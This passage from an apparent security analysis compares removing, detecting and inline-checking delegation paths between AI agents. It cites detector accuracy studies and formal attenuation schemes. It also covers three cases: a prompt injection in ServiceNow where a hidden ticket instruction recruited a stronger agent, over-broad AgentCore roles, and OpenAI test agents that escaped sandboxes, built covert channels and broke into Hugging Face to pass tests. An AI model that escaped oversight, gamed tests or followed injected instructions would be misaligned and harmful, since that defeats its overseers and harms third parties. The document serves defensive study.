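Shavit combined AgentDojo tasks into longer sessions and replaced one or two tasks in some of them with runs that contained an attack. With false alarms on 5% of normal calls, his audit caught 76% of the malicious ones. Detectors that looked for changes in a user's habits, such as which tools the agent called and how quickly, caught only 7% to 12% at the same false-alarm rate. The attacks came from the logs of a 2024 model, GPT-4o. In a small live trial with the later GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 injected instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the audit would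 catch attacks that fool newer models.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, instead built a detector that learns the normal order of tool calls from past runs. It first checks whether a new sequence fits the known patterns, then whether the details make sense together. A clinic's agent that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department fails the second check, even if the order of calls is familiar. In the best result on this clinic agent, the detector caught 96% of abnormal runs, and 97% of its alerts were correct. During a security exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 crafted anomalies, but that figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

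Anthropic's classifier compares a coding agent's actions with the user's messages. It is a form of inline enforcement because it blocks actions before they run, but its accuracy is still informative about detection. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

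BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test, with much worse results, that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Anthropic's system missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. BestHub is a secondary source, so these numbers need some caution, but they suggest that detection rates depend heavily on how closely the misuse resembles legitimate work. Shavit, Liu and colleagues, and Anthropic each tested their own detector. Apelblat and Help Net Security recommend checking agents' intent but give no detection rates.

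### How many alerts would be real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that Intake uses the Records role legitimately 900 times in a month and an attacker misuses it once. The detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate uses. On average:

false alerts = 900 × 0.01 = 9

true alerts = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

share of alerts that are real = 0.9 / (9 + 0.9) ≈ 9%

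Catching every misuse would raise the share of alarms that reflect real misuse to only 10%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 50%, so a company in this position gains far more from fewer false alarms than from better detection.

The published rates give the following results for the same 900 legitimate uses and one misuse. The researchers counted tool calls or whole runs, not role assumptions, so the comparison is rough.

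| Detector | Misuse detected | Legitimate uses flagged | False alerts per month | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 90% | 1% | 9 | 9% |
| Shavit | 76% | 5% | 45 | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues, best clinic result | 96% | 3% | 30 | 3% |
| Anthropic, real cases | 83% | 0.4% | 4 | 19% |

For Liu and colleagues, the share falls from 97% to 3% because abnormal runs made up about half of their test set but make up about one use in 900 here.

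Nine false alerts a month are manageable for one path, but a company with a hundred such paths would get 900, and its analysts might stop reading them carefully. Anthropic saw a similar problem with permission prompts in its coding tool, where users approved 93% of requests and stopped paying close attention.

Looking at whole tasks may help analysts separate real attacks from false alarms. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that each agent's calls can look normal while the combination is abnormal, and that attackers can exploit delays in collecting the agents' logs. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes attaching the same identifier to a delegated task and everything that follows from it. A rule can then raise an alert when one task touches several kinds of sensitive data, even through sub-agents, without guessing from timestamps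 which actions belong together. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents interactions between agents as a graph, and its alerts about multi-step attacks describe the attack path, which should save analysts some work.

### How much damage comes before the response

A correct alert still arrives after the first harmful action. Suppose an attacker makes an agent alter 20 customer records a minute, and the company cuts off its access after 15 minutes:

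records altered = 20 × 15 = 300

With Elastic's rule, up to five of those minutes could pass before the next search, on top of any delay in the log entry's arrival. The analyst then has to read the alert, contact the roles' owners and revoke the sessions. If the attack starts at night and nobody responds for eight hours, the total rises to 9,600 records.

Automatic revocation would be faster. If software cut off access after six minutes, the attacker could alter only 120 records. But about nine times a month, a false alert would cut off everyone using the Records role and interrupt legitimate work. The company could limit automatic revocation to the most reliable alerts, but it would then respond more slowly to the rest.

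The type of harm matters as much as the number of records. The company can restore 300 altered addresses if it has kept the old values and the log shows which ones changed, but it cannot take back 300 addresses that Intake has sent to a stranger. Some harms also need only one action, such as making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, and are complete before any detector can respond.

### When detection is enough on its own

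Detection is a reasonable sole safeguard when the company can reverse the actions and can respond before the harm becomes serious:

time to serious harm > time to detect + time to respond

An agent that edits internal help pages could meet this test. If it makes a few edits an hour, the company keeps every earlier version, and someone reads alerts within the hour, a malicious edit would probably do little damage before an employee restored the page. The company should practise restoring pages, since an untested backup may not work. Someone also has to be on duty whenever the agent runs.

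Neither of Intake's routes to harm meets the test. It can disclose customer data through Records in a single message. It can also replace a live file through Deploy. The company can restore the original, but the malicious version might copy customer data within its first minute. An engineer who reviews production changes the next morning would find the malicious file only after it had copied the data.

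## The case for narrowing the path and checking every use

Intake can leak a customer's data in a single message, so a company that keeps the path from Intake to Records needs to stop a bad use before it happens. Supporters of inline enforcement would check each action in advance and use attenuation to narrow the authority agents pass on. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) argues for treating each action a model proposes as an untrusted request, even if the agent has valid credentials.

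If this works, the company keeps the 900 lookups that removal would block, and an attacker's request fails instead of merely raising an alert.

### How authority shrinks along a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for attenuation. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that are prohibited. Two scopes combine as follows:

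S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A permission survives only if both scopes contain it, while a prohibition survives if either does. At each hand-over, the infrastructure computes:

scope of the receiving agent = scope of the delegating agent ⊓ scope of the receiving agent's role

Suppose Intake is working on a ticket and asks Records for read access to the customer table.

| | Intake's scope | Records' role | Records' scope for this request |
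|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | ticket queue, customer table | customer table, payment table | customer table |
| Actions | read, reply to the ticket's sender | read, update, delete | read |
| Data classes | contact details, orders | contact details, orders, card numbers | contact details, orders |
| Prohibited combinations | read + send to any other address | read + delete | both |

Records can normally update accounts and see card numbers, but it can't do either while handling this request. It also can't delete anything, so the ban on both reading and deleting has no effect here, though later agents still can't drop that ban.

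Suppose a malicious ticket leads Records to ask Deploy for a production change. Deploy's role covers the live servers, but Records' current scope covers only the customer table. The two have no resources in common, so Deploy can't act on the request. If an engineer starts a maintenance task whose scope includes the live servers, and Records' role includes them too, Deploy can make the change. The company can therefore keep its two production changes a month without letting people who write tickets trigger them.

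This protection works only if the system treats Records' work as part of the ticket's chain. If Records receives a message about an "urgent production fix" and starts a new task, the calculation begins again from Records' full role. In the design by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, a message carries no authority, but the agent that receives it can still use its own capabilities, which an attacker could try to exploit.

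Muruaga also limits the total damage that an agent can do. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1, based on how much it affects, how hard the harm is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In his illustration, a customer record scores 0.72 and a production database 0.88. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and

score of the resource ≤ agent's budget − budget already used

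Scopes and budgets cannot grow along a delegation chain, and what earlier agents have already used counts against each agent's budget. Muruaga uses these rules to prove that no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it.

The proof allows the reach to stay the same at every step, so a scope that is too broad at the start of the chain can stay too broad to the end. The budgets also need to be set carefully. Muruaga's default cuts the budget by 30% at each hand-over. If Intake started with a budget of 1, Records would get 0.7 and could not open a single customer record.

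### Session policies on AWS

AWS's session policies are a partial form of attenuation. In an example from *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a role can list, read, write and delete files in a storage area. The caller attaches a session policy that omits deletion, so the session can do everything the role can except delete files. For Intake's lookup, the session policy could permit only reads of the customer table.

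Without a session policy, role assumption replaces the caller's permissions instead of narrowing them, so Intake can do everything Records can, including things Intake's own permissions don't allow.

A session policy that permits only table reads also blocks the step from Records to Deploy, provided the Deploy trust policy names the Records role and not a specific session. If the session policy permits that step, the new session has all of Deploy's permissions unless the caller attaches another session policy. Muruaga's scheme carries the restriction over automatically, whereas on AWS someone has to repeat it at every step.

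To ensure that every request carries a suitable session policy, the company could have ordinary code request the Records credentials and pass the restricted credentials to Intake. The Records trust policy would then name that code's role instead of Intake's. AWS similarly recommends putting broad limits on an agent's role, task-specific limits in the session policy, and user-specific limits in the user's identity.

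Session policies have other gaps. AWS limits their text to 2,048 characters, which restricts the detail they can contain. A resource such as a storage area can have its own policy that grants access to a named session. AWS adds those permissions after it creates the session, so the session policy does not limit them. A session policy also cannot prohibit a combination of actions, because AWS decides on each request separately.

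### Including the user's permissions

The software company Red Hat applies attenuation to the person for whom an agent is working:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In its demonstration, a user called Bob has access to finance and administration documents, and a summarising agent has access to finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can open only finance and public documents. Bob can read three of the five documents himself but only two through the agent. Another agent has access to every department, but it cannot show Bob the personnel files because he lacks permission. If several agents take part, the system grants only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares.

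David C endorsed a similar rule of thumb, under which an LLM's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If the company treats the ticket's author as the user, Intake can read only that customer's account, so it cannot retrieve another customer's address even if the ticket asks for it. The company first has to verify who sent the ticket and record what each customer may see. It could limit Intake to public information when the sender is unverified.

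Red Hat's system refuses any request that has no user behind it. Under that rule, an engineer would have to start each production change that Records makes. The rule would also stop agents that work unattended overnight.

### The DelegateGuard test

*DelegateGuard* uses a fixed test to decide on each action. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a hidden clause with an instruction for the worker to send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside address.

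The worker has a grant that sets out what it may do for this task. The monitor, a program separate from the models, stores the grant and permits an action only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The agent proposing the action is the one that holds the grant. An agent that copies another's grant identifier cannot use it.
2. The action's purpose falls within the grant's purpose. Purposes work like folders, so formatting a contract summary falls within summarising the contract.
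3. The grant includes the operation. The worker may transform text and transmit it, but it may not delegate further.
4. The grant includes every label on the data. A label marks a category of data, and the worker's grant covers only confidential contract clauses, so the worker could not send a customer record.
5. The grant includes the destination. The worker may send text only to the user who asked for the summary, so the hidden instruction fails here.
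6. Nobody has revoked the grant or any earlier grant from which it descends.

A similar rule applies when one agent creates a grant for another. The new purpose must fall within the old one, and the new grant can't add any label, operation or destination. The remaining delegation depth, which is the number of further hand-overs permitted, must also go down. If the summarising agent has a depth of 1, the worker gets 0 and can't delegate to anyone. If an agent tries to create a grant with an extra destination, the monitor rejects it before the other agent can use it.

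The equivalent rule in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's design is looser in one respect. A delegated grant can have fewer uses, a shorter lifetime and less remaining depth, but it covers the same action and resource. An agent with a grant to read the whole customer table would pass on access to the whole table, though perhaps for only one use within 30 seconds.

Revoking a grant in *DelegateGuard* also revokes every grant that descends from it. This matters because agents often work from queues, so a worker may start its part after the user has cancelled the task. On AWS, an administrator has to revoke the Records and Deploy sessions separately. If both sets of permissions were grants descending from Intake's grant, revoking that grant would revoke them too.

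### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

None of the six conditions depends on what an agent did earlier. An agent with permission to read confidential records and send external mail can therefore read a record and then mail its contents to a stranger, because each action is allowed on its own.

Muruaga addresses this by storing the history of each session outside the model. When the agent reads the confidential record, the checking component adds that type of action to the history. When the agent asks to send external mail, the component refuses, because the combination of reading and sending is on the prohibited list.

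A prohibited pair applies in either order, so an agent that has sent a harmless external message cannot read a confidential record later in the session. A rule that depends on the order would allow this. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes such a rule with two states. The program starts in a state where it may send messages, and reading a file moves it permanently to a state where it may not.

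An attacker can avoid a prohibited pair by adding a step. The agent might read a record, write it to a shared document and send the document through an internal channel that the list does not cover. Muruaga therefore also makes it possible to prohibit sequences of three or more actions. The language in *VIGIL* (2026) can express similar rules about a whole run, such as requiring a certain check before a certain action. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao intervene earlier, by refusing to issue a permission that would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in that session.

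Intake is a difficult case because its job is to read customer data and send messages to outsiders. Muruaga lets the person who starts a session declare a task that needs both actions, which removes the pair from the list for that session. This would let Intake work but also remove the protection. The company would do better to let Intake reply to the ticket's sender after a read but prohibit it from sending to any other address. But the ticket's sender may be the attacker, so the company also has to limit which records Intake can read.

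### The soundness theorem

Muruaga proves that the history check is sound, meaning that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. The proof assumes that every prohibited outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types and that the list contains such a pair for each outcome. Any sequence that produces a prohibited outcome must therefore include both actions of a listed pair. When the agent proposes the later action, the earlier one is already in the history, so the component refuses it.

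The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- The list of prohibited combinations is complete.
- The component makes its decisions one at a time.
- The list does not change during the session.

The second assumption matters when agents work in parallel. Suppose one agent asks to read a confidential record while another in the same session asks to send external mail. If the component checks both requests before recording either, it finds an empty history each time and permits both. Handling requests one at a time prevents this, but agents may have to wait for one another.

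Completeness is much harder to achieve. Muruaga's procedure is to sort the tools into types of action, write down the outcomes to prevent, work out the shortest sequence that produces each, and then measure coverage:

coverage = outcomes that the list prevents ÷ outcomes that the author wrote down

Even 100% coverage guarantees nothing about an outcome missing from the list. In one of Muruaga's tests, removing a single pair from the list let about 40% of data-theft attacks succeed. The theorem is correct, but whoever writes the list must still do the hard part, which is to think of every outcome that belongs on it.

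The history also covers only one session. If the company opens a new session for each ticket, one malicious ticket could make Intake copy customer data into a shared note, and a second could make it send the note. Muruaga acknowledges this gap, and closing it would require tracking data across sessions.

### Harm from a single action

The theorem does not cover harm from a single permitted action, such as changing another customer's address. Muruaga's component has two further checks that can help. One compares the action with the task declared at the start of the session, and the other requires approval for high-impact actions. An approval works once and only for the exact action, target and inputs that the approver saw, so an attacker could not use an engineer's approval of a production change to replace a different file. Approval suits Records' two monthly changes better than Intake's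 900 lookups.

Muruaga leaves detailed checks of an action's inputs to other tools, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include one. The policy's author marks certain inputs as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and the system refuses any value for those inputs that comes only from untrusted text. If the customer number were marked as sensitive for Intake, the system would refuse a number that appears only in the ticket but accept the one from the sender's verified login.

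### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program if it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

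Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Ordinary access control qualifies, as does a ban on sending messages after reading a file. But such a monitor can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce a rule that every ticket must get a reply within an hour, because stopping Intake doesn't keep the deadline from passing. A rule that every ticket must eventually get a reply isn't a safety property, since a reply could always still arrive later.

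A rule against leaking information fails the first condition. Suppose an attacker gets Intake to reply "We will look into this" if another customer is in debt and "We are looking into this" if not. Each reply is harmless by itself. The leak occurs because the reply depends on the debt, but the monitor has only one run to examine, and one run doesn't show this dependence.

A monitor can prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no replies after reading another customer's account, but it then blocks legitimate replies too. Schneider's result implies that a monitor of this kind cannot block exactly the runs that leak information.

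*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies this line of research to agents that use tools, notes that monitors can enforce more if they can hold back an action and reinsert it later. But a monitor can only control actions that pass through it. Schneider points out that a ban on sending works only if someone has identified every way to send. An agent might, for example, send data by putting it in a web address and requesting the page. *DelegateGuard* therefore requires all tool calls, messages, memory writes and new delegations to go through the monitor, and it also requires network rules that stop agents from connecting directly to outside addresses.

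### Leaks through a permitted destination

*DelegateGuard* contains a proof that is directly relevant to Intake. It shows that if a monitor checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content or quantity of the data, an agent can send any secret to any permitted destination that outsiders can observe.

The proof takes a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its text with a secret, leaving everything else unchanged. The monitor's decision depends only on facts that have not changed, so it permits the new message too, and an outsider can read the secret. In the study's example, an agent that reviews code is allowed to post public comments, and once compromised, it posts details of a security flaw that the company has not yet announced.

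Intake is also permitted to send replies to outsiders, one of whom may be the attacker. This is consistent with Muruaga's theorem, which applies when the list prohibits combining reading and sending. If a job requires both, the company has to permit the combination, and the theorem no longer rules out the leak.

More precise labels would reduce the problem. The company could label each record with its customer and give Intake a grant for only the sender's label, so that sending another customer's record would fail the fourth condition. But the labels have to be reliable. *DelegateGuard*'s design leaves labelling to the software that fetches the data, but in its tests against an adaptive attacker, the monitor accepted whatever labels the agent declared, so a compromised agent could pass off secret text as unlabelled.

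Even reliable labels would leave some secrets unprotected, such as an internal note about the sender that carries the sender's own label. To stop Intake from revealing such a note, the company would need to check the content of replies. That check has to judge what a text reveals, so it can block harmless replies or let secrets through.

### Trusting the checker and the policy's author

Inline enforcement moves trust from the models to the component that checks them. *Delegation Without Trust* assumes that this component works correctly and that no attacker has compromised it. Muruaga makes the same assumption and extends it to the systems that verify identities, issue approvals and store records.

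The component can also become a valuable target. AWS describes a gateway through which agents call their tools, and the gateway runs under a single role that covers all the tools behind it. If the three agents in the example shared such a gateway, then:

Reach(gateway) = P(Intake) ∪ P(Records) ∪ P(Deploy)

An attacker who took over the gateway would not need to deceive any agent. AWS advises companies to limit the gateway's role to what its tools require, but the role still has to cover all the tools.

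If the component fails, legitimate work stops too. Muruaga's design refuses any action it cannot record evidence of, so an outage in the record store would stop all of Intake's lookups. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refused request. After three refusals in a row, the score is 0.27, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system revokes all the agent's permissions. If Intake used these settings, a stranger might be able to shut it down with three malicious tickets, even though the system had blocked every attack.

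The trust score recovers slowly. Each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent that has fallen from 0.8 to 0.56 after one refusal needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. At 30 lookups a day, Intake would need more than two and a half days. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would block payments until the score recovered.

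The policy's author is another source of error. The monitor in *DelegateGuard* enforces whatever grant it receives at the start of a task, even one that is too broad. In one test, adding a single outside destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks through. Other mistakes, such as a wrong label, can block legitimate work. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends that a person or a company rule confirm any new outside destination before it enters a grant.

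Writing the policy for Intake would mean defining its tasks, labels, destinations, types of action and prohibited combinations, then updating them as the tools change. Removing the path from Records to Deploy takes a few edits that another administrator can check by reading them.

Software can find some mistakes in a policy before it is deployed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao provide a program that reports where a policy could give an agent access to sensitive data and an outside channel at the same time. It also reports legitimate tasks that the policy would make impossible. The program would presumably flag Intake, whose job requires both reading customer data and sending replies. Someone at the company would still have to decide which customers' data Intake may include in a reply.

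## What three cases show about each design

How much static removal can achieve depends on whether attackers exploit paths that nobody needs or paths that a company has to keep. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 include both kinds. In ServiceNow's help-desk software and Amazon's AgentCore platform, researchers exploited broad default settings that ordinary tasks did not need. At OpenAI, test agents broke into another company's systems, starting from a service that they needed.

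Only the OpenAI case was a real incident, and security companies staged the other two. Three published cases cannot show how common each kind of path is. Nobody has rerun the cases under each design, so the assessments below of what removal, detection and inline enforcement would have changed are based on analysis rather than tests.

### A help-desk agent that called a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that process tickets. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported on an attack that Aaron Costello demonstrated at AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications.

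Costello set up two ready-made agents that only an administrator could use. One read tickets and summarised them. The other, called the Record Management agent, could read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. Costello also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but could not read other people's. AppOmni describes an attack that ran roughly as follows:

1. The ordinary user submitted a ticket with hidden instructions in its description. They told any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.
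2. An administrator asked the summarising agent to process the ticket.
3. The agent followed the instructions, and the platform brought in the Record Management agent, which copied the restricted text.
4. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the same approach to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email.

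Three default settings made the attack possible:

- The language model supported agent discovery, a feature that finds other agents to help with a task. Both of the models that customers could choose supported it.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents on the same chat channel into one team, and agents in a team could call one another.
- ServiceNow marked every agent as discoverable when a customer published it.

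An administrator who published the two agents on one channel therefore opened a delegation path between them, perhaps without realising it.

The attack also depended on the agents running, by default, with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the ordinary user who wrote the ticket. The restricted ticket's access rules worked correctly, blocking the ordinary user and allowing the administrator. The agents were confused deputies that used the administrator's access on the ordinary user's behalf.

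According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, agents still run as the invoking user by default. The document warns customers that an access control list determines who can start an agent, not what the agent can do afterwards. Such a list would have made no difference in Costello's test, because an administrator started the agent.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings. The reply was accurate, since no component had malfunctioned, but each customer still had to find and close the path. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow later removed the Record Management agent from the product, after Costello reported a separate flaw in October 2025. The removal closed every path to that agent, including any that customers had not noticed.

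AppOmni advises customers to split agents into teams by task, require human approval for powerful tools, and monitor what agents do. Customers can do the first two with ServiceNow's own settings. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the advice to monitor because it sells a monitoring product, AgentGuard, which it promotes in the same article.

Splitting the teams would have stopped this attack with little loss of function, because summarising a ticket does not require an agent that can rewrite other records. The summarising agent might still have followed the instructions, but it could not have called a stronger agent. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse the abilities of the agents within one team. For example, if a company let the summarising agent save its summary in the ticket, an attacker might get the agent to include restricted text, because it would still read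 with the administrator's privileges.

Monitoring would probably have detected the attack if the logs recorded calls between agents. A summarising task that ends with a change to a ticket's description is unusual, and AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* now list configurable email alerts for anomalies in agents' behaviour. But the ordinary user could read the restricted text as soon as it appeared in their ticket. An alert would have been more useful when Costello made a user an administrator, because the company could have withdrawn that role before the user did much with it.

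For inline enforcement, ServiceNow offers a supervised mode. The company's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that a person must review a supervised tool's action before the tool makes significant changes. An administrator who saw that an agent was about to replace one ticket's description with another's would have had good reason to refuse, though people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Supervision also depends on a setting that is off by default. If a customer turns it on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised.

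ServiceNow can also narrow an agent's permissions automatically, through a feature called role filtering:

roles of the agent = roles of the invoking user ∩ roles approved for the agent

A suitable filter would have stopped the Record Management agent from making anyone an administrator. It would not have stopped the copying, because that agent needs to read and update tickets to do its job. Red Hat's rule, which combines the permissions of the user and the agent, has the same weakness here, since the user is the administrator. To block the copying, the calculation has to include the ticket's author:

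permissions for this ticket = administrator's ∩ agent's ∩ ticket author's

The author could not read the restricted ticket, so under this rule the agents could not read it on the author's behalf. This is the rule of thumb David C endorsed, applied to text that passes through an administrator's session.

### Roles that covered every agent in the account

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of AgentCore's starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent. The toolkit created a runtime for the agent, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its software image (a package of its code and settings), and an IAM role.

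The role that the toolkit generated had permissions over every agent's resources in the same AWS account.

| Permission in the generated role | What a compromised agent could do | Whose permissions apply to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Download software images | Obtain the code and settings of any agent in the account | The compromised agent's |
| Use memory stores | Read or alter any agent's stored conversations | The compromised agent's |
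| Call code interpreters | Run code in any interpreter in the account | The interpreter's |
| Start agents | Send instructions to any agent in the account | The other agent's |

The permissions were also more dangerous together. To use another agent's memory, an attacker needed an identifier for it, and Unit 42 found one in that agent's software image, which the generated role was allowed to download.

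A code interpreter is a tool that runs code an agent has written. On AgentCore, each interpreter has its own role, and the code it runs has that role's permissions. If the interpreter's role can read a payroll database and the agent's role cannot, the agent can still get the data by sending the interpreter code that reads it. The agent does not need to assume the interpreter's role or obtain its credentials.

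Suppose the company in the example removes every role assumption between its three agents, then moves them to AgentCore with generated roles. It also sets up an interpreter that can change production, intended only for Deploy. A search that follows role assumptions finds:

Reach(Intake) = P(Intake)

If the search also follows calls to interpreters, it finds:

Reach(Intake) = P(Intake) ∪ P(interpreter)

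Intake can now change production, although no trust policy lists Intake. Its own permissions policy grants this access as permission to call a tool. Intake could also start Records and Deploy and send them instructions, so a complete search would include their permissions too.

Generated roles create many delegation paths at once. If each of *n* agents can start all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1) paths between them. Three agents have 6 paths and 20 agents have 380, and no administrator considered any of them individually.

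An attacker can take a slower route through memory, because text that one agent writes into another's memory can influence what the second agent later does with its own permissions. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced all four kinds of access in the table. In his test, AgentCore turned a planted instruction into a lasting memory record, so the instruction remained in use after the session ended. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, a company that sells simulated attacks of this kind.

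These were research demonstrations, and neither Unit 42 nor Torkura reports an attack on a real customer. An attacker would first have to compromise one agent. Torkura notes that calling another interpreter raises the attacker's privileges only if that interpreter's role has permissions the compromised agent lacks.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the generated roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". Its documentation now warns that they are for development and testing. According to Torkura, AWS users are now advised to replace the toolkit with a newer one. The warning does not change roles that customers have already deployed, so anyone who did not realize they were for development and testing may still be exposed.

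Removal would have closed nearly all of these paths without blocking useful work. An agent normally needs its own memory and interpreter, so the administrator can name those in the policy instead of allowing every memory and interpreter. If Intake needs to start Records, the policy can name Records alone. Unit 42 considers a custom role like this the most effective mitigation. The administrator would also have to inspect existing memories, because narrowing a role does not delete instructions an attacker has already planted.

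Detection would have performed poorly with the default logs. Torkura found that CloudTrail did not record when agents read or wrote memory, used interpreters, or started other agents unless the customer turned on an additional type of logging. Even then, an analyst could see that one agent had written to another's memory, but not the text it wrote, because CloudTrail hid it. Elastic's rule for role chaining would not have helped, because calling an interpreter is not a role assumption. Torkura's automated attack also took less than a minute, and that rule runs every five minutes.

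AWS checked each request before it ran and approved it because the generated policy allowed it. A second monitor would have helped only if its rules were narrower than the policy. Inline enforcement is more useful on the delegation paths that remain after others are removed. For example, if Intake may start Records, a monitor can check which customer's data each request concerns.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

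The July 2026 incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get passing scores on their tests. No outside attacker had prompted them, through a malicious ticket or otherwise. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

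The sandboxes in these tests had no direct internet access, but the agents needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore let them use an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. Many workloads used the same credential for this service. In May, agents began using the service to leave notes for one another. The shared credential already allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

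*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the channel that agents used during the attack. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to send messages on the main channel.

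The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, so their counts are estimates. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but the researchers had access to the messages and did not depend on OpenAI's account of them.

The channel served as a delegation path in two ways. Agents used it to assign work to one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. Agents also used it to share credentials. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed on the internet and posted them for the rest. For *n* agents on the channel, the reach of each one was therefore at least:

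P(agent 1) ∪ P(agent 2) ∪ … ∪ P(agent *n*)

Credentials that any agent found added to this total, as did the package service's internet access, which agents gained by exploiting flaws in the service. OpenAI concludes that cutting off direct internet access was not enough, because shared services could provide what it calls "transitive paths" to the outside.

OpenAI's monitoring produced several warnings before anyone stopped the agents.

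| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts the first message through the package service |
| Late May | An internal team observes an agent using the channel and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the channel, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the package service |
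| July 6–7 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and resumes its security tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new channel |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity leads to a wider investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 |

The July 19 alert came 68 days after the first message and eight days after the break-in began, but the June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the channel or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

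OpenAI tried removal before the break-in. On July 5 and 6, it withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the package service and restricted the requests that agents could make. Rebuilding the service also erased the old channel. Two days later, agents had created another channel. OpenAI had removed particular ways of using the service, but the agents still shared it and could see each other's activity there.

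After the break-in, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment. Doing so in early July would probably have blocked this attack, since the service was the agents' main route to the internet. But it would also have stopped the agents from installing packages they needed. A less disruptive option would have been to give each agent its own copy of an approved set of packages, with no connection to the internet or to other agents. Tasks that needed a package outside that set would then have failed. Even this would not have closed every route in the wider research environment, where some agents had reached outside sites in May through a separate web-access service.

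OpenAI detected the problem early enough to prevent the break-in but did not do so. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had understood it and had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says that its current system, which monitors the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that assessment in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it.

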